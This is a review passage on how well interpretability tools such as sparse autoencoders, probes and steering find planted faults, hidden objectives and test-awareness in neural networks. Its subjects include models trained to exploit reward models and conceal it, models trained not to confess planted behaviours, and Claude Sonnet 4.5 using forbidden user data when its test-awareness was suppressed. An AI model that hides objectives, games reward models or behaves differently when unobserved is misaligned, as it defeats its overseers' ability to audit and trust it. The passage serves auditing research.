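They then tested nine feature-synthesis methods, such as feature visualisation, which construct images that push the network towards a chosen answer. For each trojan, people looked at the images a method had produced for the wrong answer and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine.

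None of the methods helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time on average. Guessing would score 12.5%. If the people who didn't recognise a trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that only about 43% had recognised it:

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} \approx 0.43$$

No method worked for the style trojans in general. Visualising the output neuron for the wrong answer helped more than visualising ten internal neurons that contribute to it. The researchers thought this was because networks usually use many neurons to recognise a feature, and because internal neurons also respond to things unrelated to the trigger.

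The group that saw images from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper often cites this result to argue for building a toolbox of methods. But this group also saw more images than the others. A fairer control would have shown people the same number of images from the best single method.

The test was easier than real debugging because people chose from a list of possible triggers, and the methods started from the wrong answer that the trojan produced. An engineer looking for an unknown fault would have neither the list nor the wrong answer, and would have to search all 1,000 of the classifier's possible answers.

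Three of the best-performing methods also came from Casper and his collaborators. One was an earlier method of his, and the other two were variants the researchers designed after seeing it do best on the same 12 trojans. Their scores might be lower on trojans the researchers had not already studied. This matters less for the main finding, since even these methods did badly.

The paper also tested 16 saliency methods. Saliency maps can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the user's images, so the researchers used images that already contained the patch and measured how well each map matched its position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector in both networks tested. Occlusion suits a trigger confined to one small square, but the researchers warn that it is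 known to work poorly on features that are very small, very large or spread over several places.

Casper and colleagues doubted that failure on their benchmark was strong evidence against a method, because it covered only 12 trojans and one form of question. But the result is discouraging for someone who wants to use saliency maps to find faults, because the benchmark supplied the images that most users would lack.

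### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others described a similar test for language models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model's objective was to do whatever it believed these programs would rate highly, and the researchers trained it to conceal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model.

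Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it and read its answers. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery*, inspecting active SAE latents.

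The game met the conditions for a blind test, and it shows that people can find a hidden objective they did not know about in advance. Google DeepMind's team considers it a good example of a practical task that tests understanding. The game is weaker evidence for interpretability tools, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. To separate the contributions of the data and the weights, the researchers would have needed another team with the data but no access to the model's internals.

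Four teams are also too few to show that access mattered. If access made no difference and only one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with less access. The researchers couldn't repeat the game with the same people, who would already know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat an audit many times. They gave different versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each. For example, one version always flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

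The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used one of two methods to train them not to. The weaker method trained the model only to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised answers that did. With 14 behaviours, this gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

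The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most trials it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that at least one of them describes the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
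| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. None of these methods requires access to the model's activations. The methods helped only when a second language model generated many different prompts for them.

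The five tools that use activations were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The logit lens converts a layer's activations into word predictions as if they came from the final layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger protection, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

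SAEs did help in one case that the paper describes in detail. One model expresses scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With an SAE, it noticed latents related to AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling with generated prompts. The model was one of 12 the researchers had used while developing the tools, so this case is weaker evidence than one from a model they had not used.

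The comparison between tools isn't quite equal, because their output doesn't count towards the limit of 25,000 tokens. With the generated prompts, the agent therefore benefited from a second language model's work without using up its own allowance. The result is just as useful to an auditor who has the extra computing power, but it's unclear how much of the lead comes from the techniques themselves.

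The benchmark also measures how well a particular agent uses each tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never used it. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between the information a tool provides and what the agent achieves with it. The tools might rank differently with a more capable agent, so a low score is good evidence against using a tool with this agent, but weaker evidence that the tool's output contains nothing useful.

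Later researchers have used AuditBench to test new methods. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) introduces an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text completion with generated prompts, so the lead may be much smaller than six percentage points.

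### Whether planted faults are easier to find

The main doubt about all these tests is whether success on planted faults predicts success on natural ones. Casper and colleagues pointed out that networks learn an especially strong link between a trojan's trigger and its output, which may make trojans much easier to find than natural faults.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found direct evidence for a similar problem in language models. They studied 33 models that other researchers had trained further on narrow subjects to give them a particular behaviour. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on text unrelated to the behaviour. The difference still revealed the subject of the training, and an agent that could see it did significantly better than agents that could only chat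 with the models.

Developers usually train a deployed model on many kinds of data, which should leave weaker and more scattered traces. A method that only picks up strong traces could therefore do well on planted behaviours and be useless for natural ones. In the formula above, this makes $P(S\mid \text{not }U)$ high, so success is only weak evidence of usefulness.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training procedure matters. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with seven different procedures. They adjusted the training so that the models would show the quirk about equally often, because a stronger quirk might have been easier to find.

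The researchers usually found large differences between the versions of a quirk that were easiest and hardest to find with activation oracles, steering and two methods that turn activations into words. One procedure mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. Quirks planted this way were often among the hardest to find. They were usually even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. The researchers also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they got so little valid signal.

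The ranking of the other procedures changed with the quirk, the tool and the model, so researchers can't correct for the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The models were much smaller than those in AuditBench, and the differences may not be the same size in larger models.

Some planted behaviours may instead be too hard to find because the training that plants them damages the model. Wang and colleagues found that the released car-buying models scored only 86% as well as the original on a test of general conversation. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason, apparently because its training had rewarded only "yes" or "no". The researchers retrained 80 such models with a less damaging procedure. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the better the logit lens tended to reveal its decision rule.

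They found the same pattern in 19 of the models with harmless quirks. A model's score on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.76 with how clearly the logit lens revealed its quirk. The training procedure might affect both, so the correlation doesn't prove that damage hides quirks. Still, it is a reason not to assume that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, because damage to the model could make a method miss a planted fault even if the method could find natural ones.

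Wang and colleagues recommend comparing every such model with the original before using it, to check that it still has its general knowledge and writes naturally. If it has changed too much, researchers can average its weights with the original's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

The model keeps all of its new training at $q = 1$ and is the original model at $q = 0$. Researchers can look for a value in between that preserves the planted behaviour but removes most of the damage.

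Researchers also need to confirm that the planted behaviour is present. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama models showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the original model. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. An auditor who fails to find a behaviour in one of the other six may not have made a mistake.

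### Tests on behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid these problems by testing methods on behaviour they did not create, if they have another way to know the right answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) uses censored Chinese language models, which give false answers to some questions whose correct answers are known. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. Probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that needed less computation.

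Kane and colleagues tested a method on planted and natural behaviours. They train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden circumstance should learn to show it openly with fewer changes. They tried this on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code it cannot run. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, the model achieved 64% of the score it reached when all of them could. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in this model. An auditor must already suspect the right behaviour to use this method, and the researchers have not compared it with others in a realistic audit.

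Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from language models' responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code, claiming in 26 of 30 attempts that "randomNum(10, 2)" returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The misleading names were evidently a large part of the cause.

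The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE on the model. For both models in the main test, agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. The result was the same across three families of language model used as agents.

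Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools had helped with planted behaviours. When a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. In the code example, the cause was already visible in the conversation, and the agent needed to know that this was what had caused the mistake. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included that connection only 0.6% of the time.

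This is good evidence that these tools don't help a capable agent predict the effects of edits to a prompt. It is weaker evidence about whether they help suggest new hypotheses, because the test supplied the hypotheses. The researchers also excluded steering and other interventions, because an agent that could intervene could nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Since anyone with access to the model can try an edit directly, the test is a proxy for questions that people can't settle that way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested.

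## How interpretability methods compare with simpler methods on practical tasks

SAEBench's probing scores rank SAEs against one another, but someone who wants to detect a concept also needs to know whether to use an SAE at all. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by comparing SAE probes with ordinary classifiers.

### Probing on 113 datasets

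Each of their 113 datasets consists of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations at the last token. They built SAE probes much as in SAEBench, but with 16 or 128 latents. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers directly on the activations, including a logistic regression and a small neural network.

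They expected SAEs to help most when the data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half the labels, and tested probes on texts unlike the training texts.

Researchers who train many SAE probes and report the best test score will make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. This person picks whichever method does best on separate validation data, and the question is how much better the choice turns out when SAE probes are among the options:

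$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice with SAE probes}) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice without them})$$

AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. $\Delta$ can be negative because a method that does better than another on the validation data may do worse on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, someone choosing probes by validation score would have picked a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement at any setting with scarce data or rare classes. Validation data would have been misleading when labels were wrong or texts were unfamiliar, so for those cases the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with wrong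 labels and often worse on unfamiliar texts.

One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It was not active on the French phrase at all. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", fit the English text but misidentified the concept.

### How the baseline changed the result

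Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines. That study used one dataset, and its SAE probes took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on a random selection of their datasets, SAE probes beat the best last-token baseline on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes used only the last token.

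But now the SAE probes could use the whole text and the baselines could not. Anthropic had given its baseline the highest activation of each neuron, which works poorly because a high value of a single neuron seldom means anything in particular. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one. Their probe learns a direction $\mathbf{v}$ for the concept and another, $\mathbf{q}$, that decides how much weight each token $t$ gets:

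$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q}}}$$

With this probe among the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. A paper that left out this baseline could have reported that SAE probes win on about a fifth of datasets. The paper reports using 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the rise and fall in the share may come from only eight or nine datasets.

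In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described their results as substantially more negative than those in a post they had published a few months earlier.

The researchers also found that logistic regression could largely reproduce two promising results about faulty datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But when they ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation, which would have given the same clue. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they noticed through a latent that some ungrammatical sentences were labelled as grammatical. Logistic regression also picked out such sentences,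 but the latent was considerably more accurate on the examples that a panel of three language models judged to be mislabelled.

To test whether better SAEs changed the result, the researchers compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledged that probing is itself a proxy for usefulness, and that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help probes only a little. Someone could still find a way of using SAEs that outperforms the baselines, but would have to put the same effort into improving the baselines for the comparison to be fair.

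### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both concept detection and steering. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included hard negatives, texts in which a related word appears in a different sense.

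The simplest rival is difference in means. The researcher averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, averages those on texts that don't, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in H^+}\mathbf{h} \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in H^-}\mathbf{h}$$

She can then steer with $\mathbf{w}$, or detect the concept by measuring how far an activation points along it.

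For steering, another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the user's instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, though its ordinary average would be 1.33. Steering so strongly that it ruins the text also scores 0.

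| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
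| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The SAE row for detection understates how well SAE latents can detect concepts. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the automatic labels of the SAE's own latents. A latent with a wrong label is tested on a concept it doesn't represent and scores poorly, even though taking concepts from these labels seems to favour SAEs. When the researchers chose latents using the training examples instead of the labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the labels, as the researchers partly acknowledged.

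Even a score of 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, which requires no access to the model. The language model that wrote the texts probably used telltale words, and detecting a concept that a word count can detect is not a demanding test for methods that read activations.

Labels are a less likely explanation for the steering result, because choosing the latent with the training examples didn't improve it. Other methods also steered poorly. Linear probes were among the best detectors but among the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily work for steering. Difference in means beat the SAE in only 58.7% of comparisons, and both were far behind prompting. ReFT-r1 did much better, but Wu and colleagues designed it and published it with the benchmark.

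Prompting has an advantage in a test of whether a model can work a topic into its answer, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Its lead over SAEs was also larger on the bigger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAEs scored around 0.17 on both. A fairer test for steering might use behaviour that a prompt can't reliably produce, as in an audit where the model may recognise that the prompt is a test.

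### Better-chosen latents

The most direct reply came from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) in *Steering LLMs?*. They thought SAEs had performed poorly because of the automatic labels, so they labelled latents with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity identified the posts with that tag. They dropped tags with too few posts, dropped latents that a separate test predicted would steer badly, and then kept the 50 best matches.

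Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, at least for several forums, but remained below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random latents with their usual labels, they got results much like those in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some SAE latents steer well, which one couldn't have told from the AxBench average. It doesn't establish that SAEs match LoRA, because they did not run LoRA on the new concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the AxBench concepts. They suggested that the simpler labels might be the reason, and LoRA might have scored higher too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best latents, whereas LoRA's score is an average over all of AxBench's concepts.

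Jørgensen and Hansen also attributed the difference to Wu and colleagues using one steering strength for every latent. But the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more test prompts to choose the strength, which may have helped a little.

Nobody in this exchange has compared SAE steering with a difference in means computed from the same tagged posts, which would be the most informative comparison. Researchers who have labelled posts to choose a latent can use those same posts to build a direction without an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products, and describe it as controlled damage to the model. They think it is useful in research, where steering with a latent and getting text about baseball is good evidence that the latent's baseball label is right.

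### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on a practical task. They tried to detect harmful requests from users, even when disguised with a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's refusals).

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking for synonyms of the words in a harmful request. A probe that had learned to spot alarming words or one style of jailbreak should have done badly.

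An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't separate the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

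Samuel Marks, who worked on the auditing game, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims made for SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he argued, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than one that used everything. He thought the experiment tested a more general idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that there had never been much reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a close second would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, or that harmful intent wasn't a single concept in the model.

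Another of the team's results bears on this. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which combines all the active latents. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

A probe on the reconstruction can use only the first term. It did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the full activations, so the SAE seems to have discarded information about harmful intent. A perfect SAE would not have caused this loss, and limiting the probe to a few latents can't explain it. Marks's objection therefore applies to the probes with few latents but not to this result.

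SAEs did help the team clean its data. Using the latents, the team found that harmful and harmless prompts in the training set differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and it removed these differences before comparing the methods. Removing them slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting. But Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time. The experiment was one of the negative results behind the team's change of priorities.

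### Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, is the best-known case of interpretability solving a problem for a developer. The edit that raised the measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8% used a single direction, so this success didn't depend on a whole dictionary. Once researchers have named a concept, AxBench gives a reason to prefer such a direction, since difference in means steered somewhat better than SAE latents. But in the audit, researchers also studied several directions they called features. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, they compared the model at different stages of training, rather than starting from a concept alone, and found that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" had become much more active on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

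They then suppressed features like this one while an automated auditor put the model into difficult situations, and also ran control settings. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally refused to use the data. With the feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. Anthropic pointed out that each example could be a fluke, but suppressing such features increased unethical behaviour overall. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news report on the audit, describes an increase in only some cases.

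The misbehaviour could be a side effect of the edit, so Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without it. It sampled ten answers to each of 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier version of the model and checked whether the features were more active when the model behaved well. Among answers that didn't mention being in a test, the features predicted good behaviour weakly but better than chance, and explained a small part of why the model behaved well in one attempt and badly in another.

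The 8% is therefore evidence that the model's awareness of being tested made it misbehave less, but it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. The figure could be too low if suppression removes only some of the awareness, or too high if suppression has side effects. In all of these experiments, the model still behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models.

Anthropic did not compare the edit with an alternative method in these analyses. The obvious alternative is a test that the model can't distinguish from real use. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and it would have less use for the edit if it could make them easily. In 2025 it could not, so this case is more persuasive than one in which someone could have written a better prompt.

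Anthropic has since used SAEs in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to estimate which latents affected the model's behaviour, and the latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These labels would be alarming if they were right, but earlier experiments showed that sensible labels often mislead. The latents would count as a practical success only if auditors learned something from them that they could not have learned as easily by reading the model's output.

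### Finding a concept or detecting one

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, proposed an explanation for the mixed record. They argued that SAEs are weak at tasks like probing and steering, where the researcher names a concept and the method has to act on it. They argued that SAEs are strong at tasks where the method has to find a concept the researcher didn't know to look for. This can be a familiar concept, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

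Their best example is a method Movva and others had developed for finding out what makes people click on headlines. The researchers use a language model to turn each headline into a list of numbers, then train an SAE on these lists. They select the latents that best predict the number of clicks, and a language model describes each one in words. These descriptions become hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks.

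The researchers then test each hypothesis without the SAE. A language model marks which headlines fit the description, and the researchers check whether those headlines got more clicks. Missing half the headlines about protests would ruin a detector, but it does little harm here because the researchers use the latent only to suggest the hypothesis. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas, using topic models or skipping the SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

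SAEs outperformed real baselines in this comparison, but the hypotheses were about headlines and readers, not about what a neural network computes. An SAE could be very useful for this task even if it described the language model it was trained on poorly. Other teams have used the approach to study models through their outputs. One found that the larger of two versions of the language model OLMo 2 was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another studied the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots and found that people often preferred toxic answers.

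SAEs are likely to be worse than linear probes at detecting a known concept. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and use them to fit a probe to that specific concept. An SAE's latents are learned without reference to the concept, and the SAE discards some of the information in the activations. Researchers who don't have a concept in mind have no examples to train a probe on, so the probe loses its main advantage.

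The table sorts the main results by whether the researchers knew the concept and had examples of it. The sixth row comes from Marks, and the last from AuditBench.

| Task | Concept known? | Examples of it? | How SAEs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify texts in 113 datasets | Yes | Yes | No better than simpler probes |
| Detect harmful intent | Yes | Yes | Worse than a linear probe |
| Steer towards a named topic | Yes | Yes | Worse than prompting |
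| Find what attracts readers to headlines | No | No | Better than several rivals |
| Find faults in a dataset | No | No | Found some, but so did simpler probes |
| Remove gender from a classifier of professions | Yes | No | Worked, but so did deleting gendered words |
| Find a model's hidden behaviour | No | No | Gave little help |

The distinction fits the negative results well, though Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. It is worse at predicting where SAEs will outperform simpler methods. Of the three tasks in which the concept was unknown, they did so clearly only on headlines. Marks reported that in the auditing game, too, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

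Peng and colleagues also counted Anthropic's studies of rhyming and arithmetic in Claude as successes at discovery. Those studies found things that few people would have guessed, and follow-up interventions supported the account of rhyming. But they didn't compare SAEs with other methods, so they don't show that SAEs are the best way to make such discoveries. In the discussion with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers likewise said that SAEs might be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they were better than methods that use only a model's answers and don't require training an SAE first.

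SAEs have also occasionally outperformed simpler methods on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both cite an experiment in which researchers used an SAE to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The SAE did better than the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues considered this setting somewhat niche, because regular expressions are a simple concept that SAEs probably capture easily.

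Marks estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He thinks the most valuable cases lie between discovery and detection, where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolate it. For example, a model's answers might reflect its own representation of what is true or its prediction of what people believe. If the two always match in the available data, no one can label examples where they differ, so a probe can't be trained to tell them apart.

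Marks and his colleagues ran a small test of this idea on a classifier of professions, whose training data tied profession to gender, as in SAEBench's SCR score. They inspected the latents the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed to concern gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. The SAE made this possible because people could read the latents' labels and decide which to delete. Others later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected the SAE approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

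So the availability of examples seems to matter more than whether the concept is known. But that doesn't explain why SAEs helped with headlines and not with hidden behaviours, since examples were missing in both. A likely reason is that the headline researchers had click counts, which they could use to pick a few promising latents out of thousands and then to check each hypothesis. The auditing agent had no such measure, so it had to guess which of the active latents were odd, and it got no feedback on its guesses until it submitted its answer.

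## Whether practical usefulness is the right standard

The poor results of SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful intent count against them only if they are meant to help with such tasks. Casper thinks they are. His argument has two premises:

1. Researchers pursue interpretability for practical ends, above all to make AI systems safer.
2. A method that serves those ends should be able to show it on tasks that are available now.

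It follows that work without such tests has not yet shown its worth.

The first premise is true of much of the field but not all of it. Sharkey and colleagues list scientific goals alongside practical ones. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, also values what interpretability offers linguistics and cognitive science. Someone who studies a network only to learn how it represents grammar needs evidence that her account is true, but she has not claimed that it will have practical uses.

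It is much harder for researchers to reject practical usefulness as a standard when they justify their work by its practical benefits. Casper aimed his best-known criticism at Anthropic, which says its interpretability research is meant to make AI safer in the real world.

### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper came out on 21 May and applied SAEs to Claude Sonnet, whereas Anthropic's paper from the previous October had studied a one-layer model. Casper gave his verdict the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). The full wording of his predictions is still available on the betting site Manifold, under *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

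| | Prediction | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at what activates the latents and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Met |
| 2 | Researchers steer with latents they picked because they looked interpretable | 95% | Met |
| 3 | A selected example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Met |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the SAE beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | Not met |
| 5 | Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data did not exercise | 20% | Not met |
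| 6 | Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was represented in the SAE's training data | 25% | Not met |
| 7 | They find and fix a new fault that was not represented there | 5% | Not met |
| 8 | The SAE detects anomalies without having seen examples | 15% | Not met |
| 9 | Researchers make a model more robust by training it while disturbing the SAE's latents | 10% | Not met |
| 10 | They make arbitrary edits, not ones suggested by the latents | 5% | Not met |

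Casper then scored the paper. For a prediction with probability $p$, it gained $1-p$ if it did the thing and lost $p$ if it did not:

$$(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) - (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = -0.74$$

Subtracting the 3.74 successes Casper expected from the three he counted gives the same figure. He concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, although his forecasts had been good, since everything he thought likely had happened and nothing else had.

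The score is weak evidence of a disappointing paper. If the predictions were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave a one in three chance that none of the last seven would come true:

$$0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.33$$

The score also gives looking at latents the same weight as fixing an unknown fault. Casper's case is better supported by the difference between the first three predictions and the rest. Researchers had already done the kinds of work described in the first three, and none of it would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. For several of the others, he named a competing method that the SAE would have to beat, such as screening the training data in the sixth.

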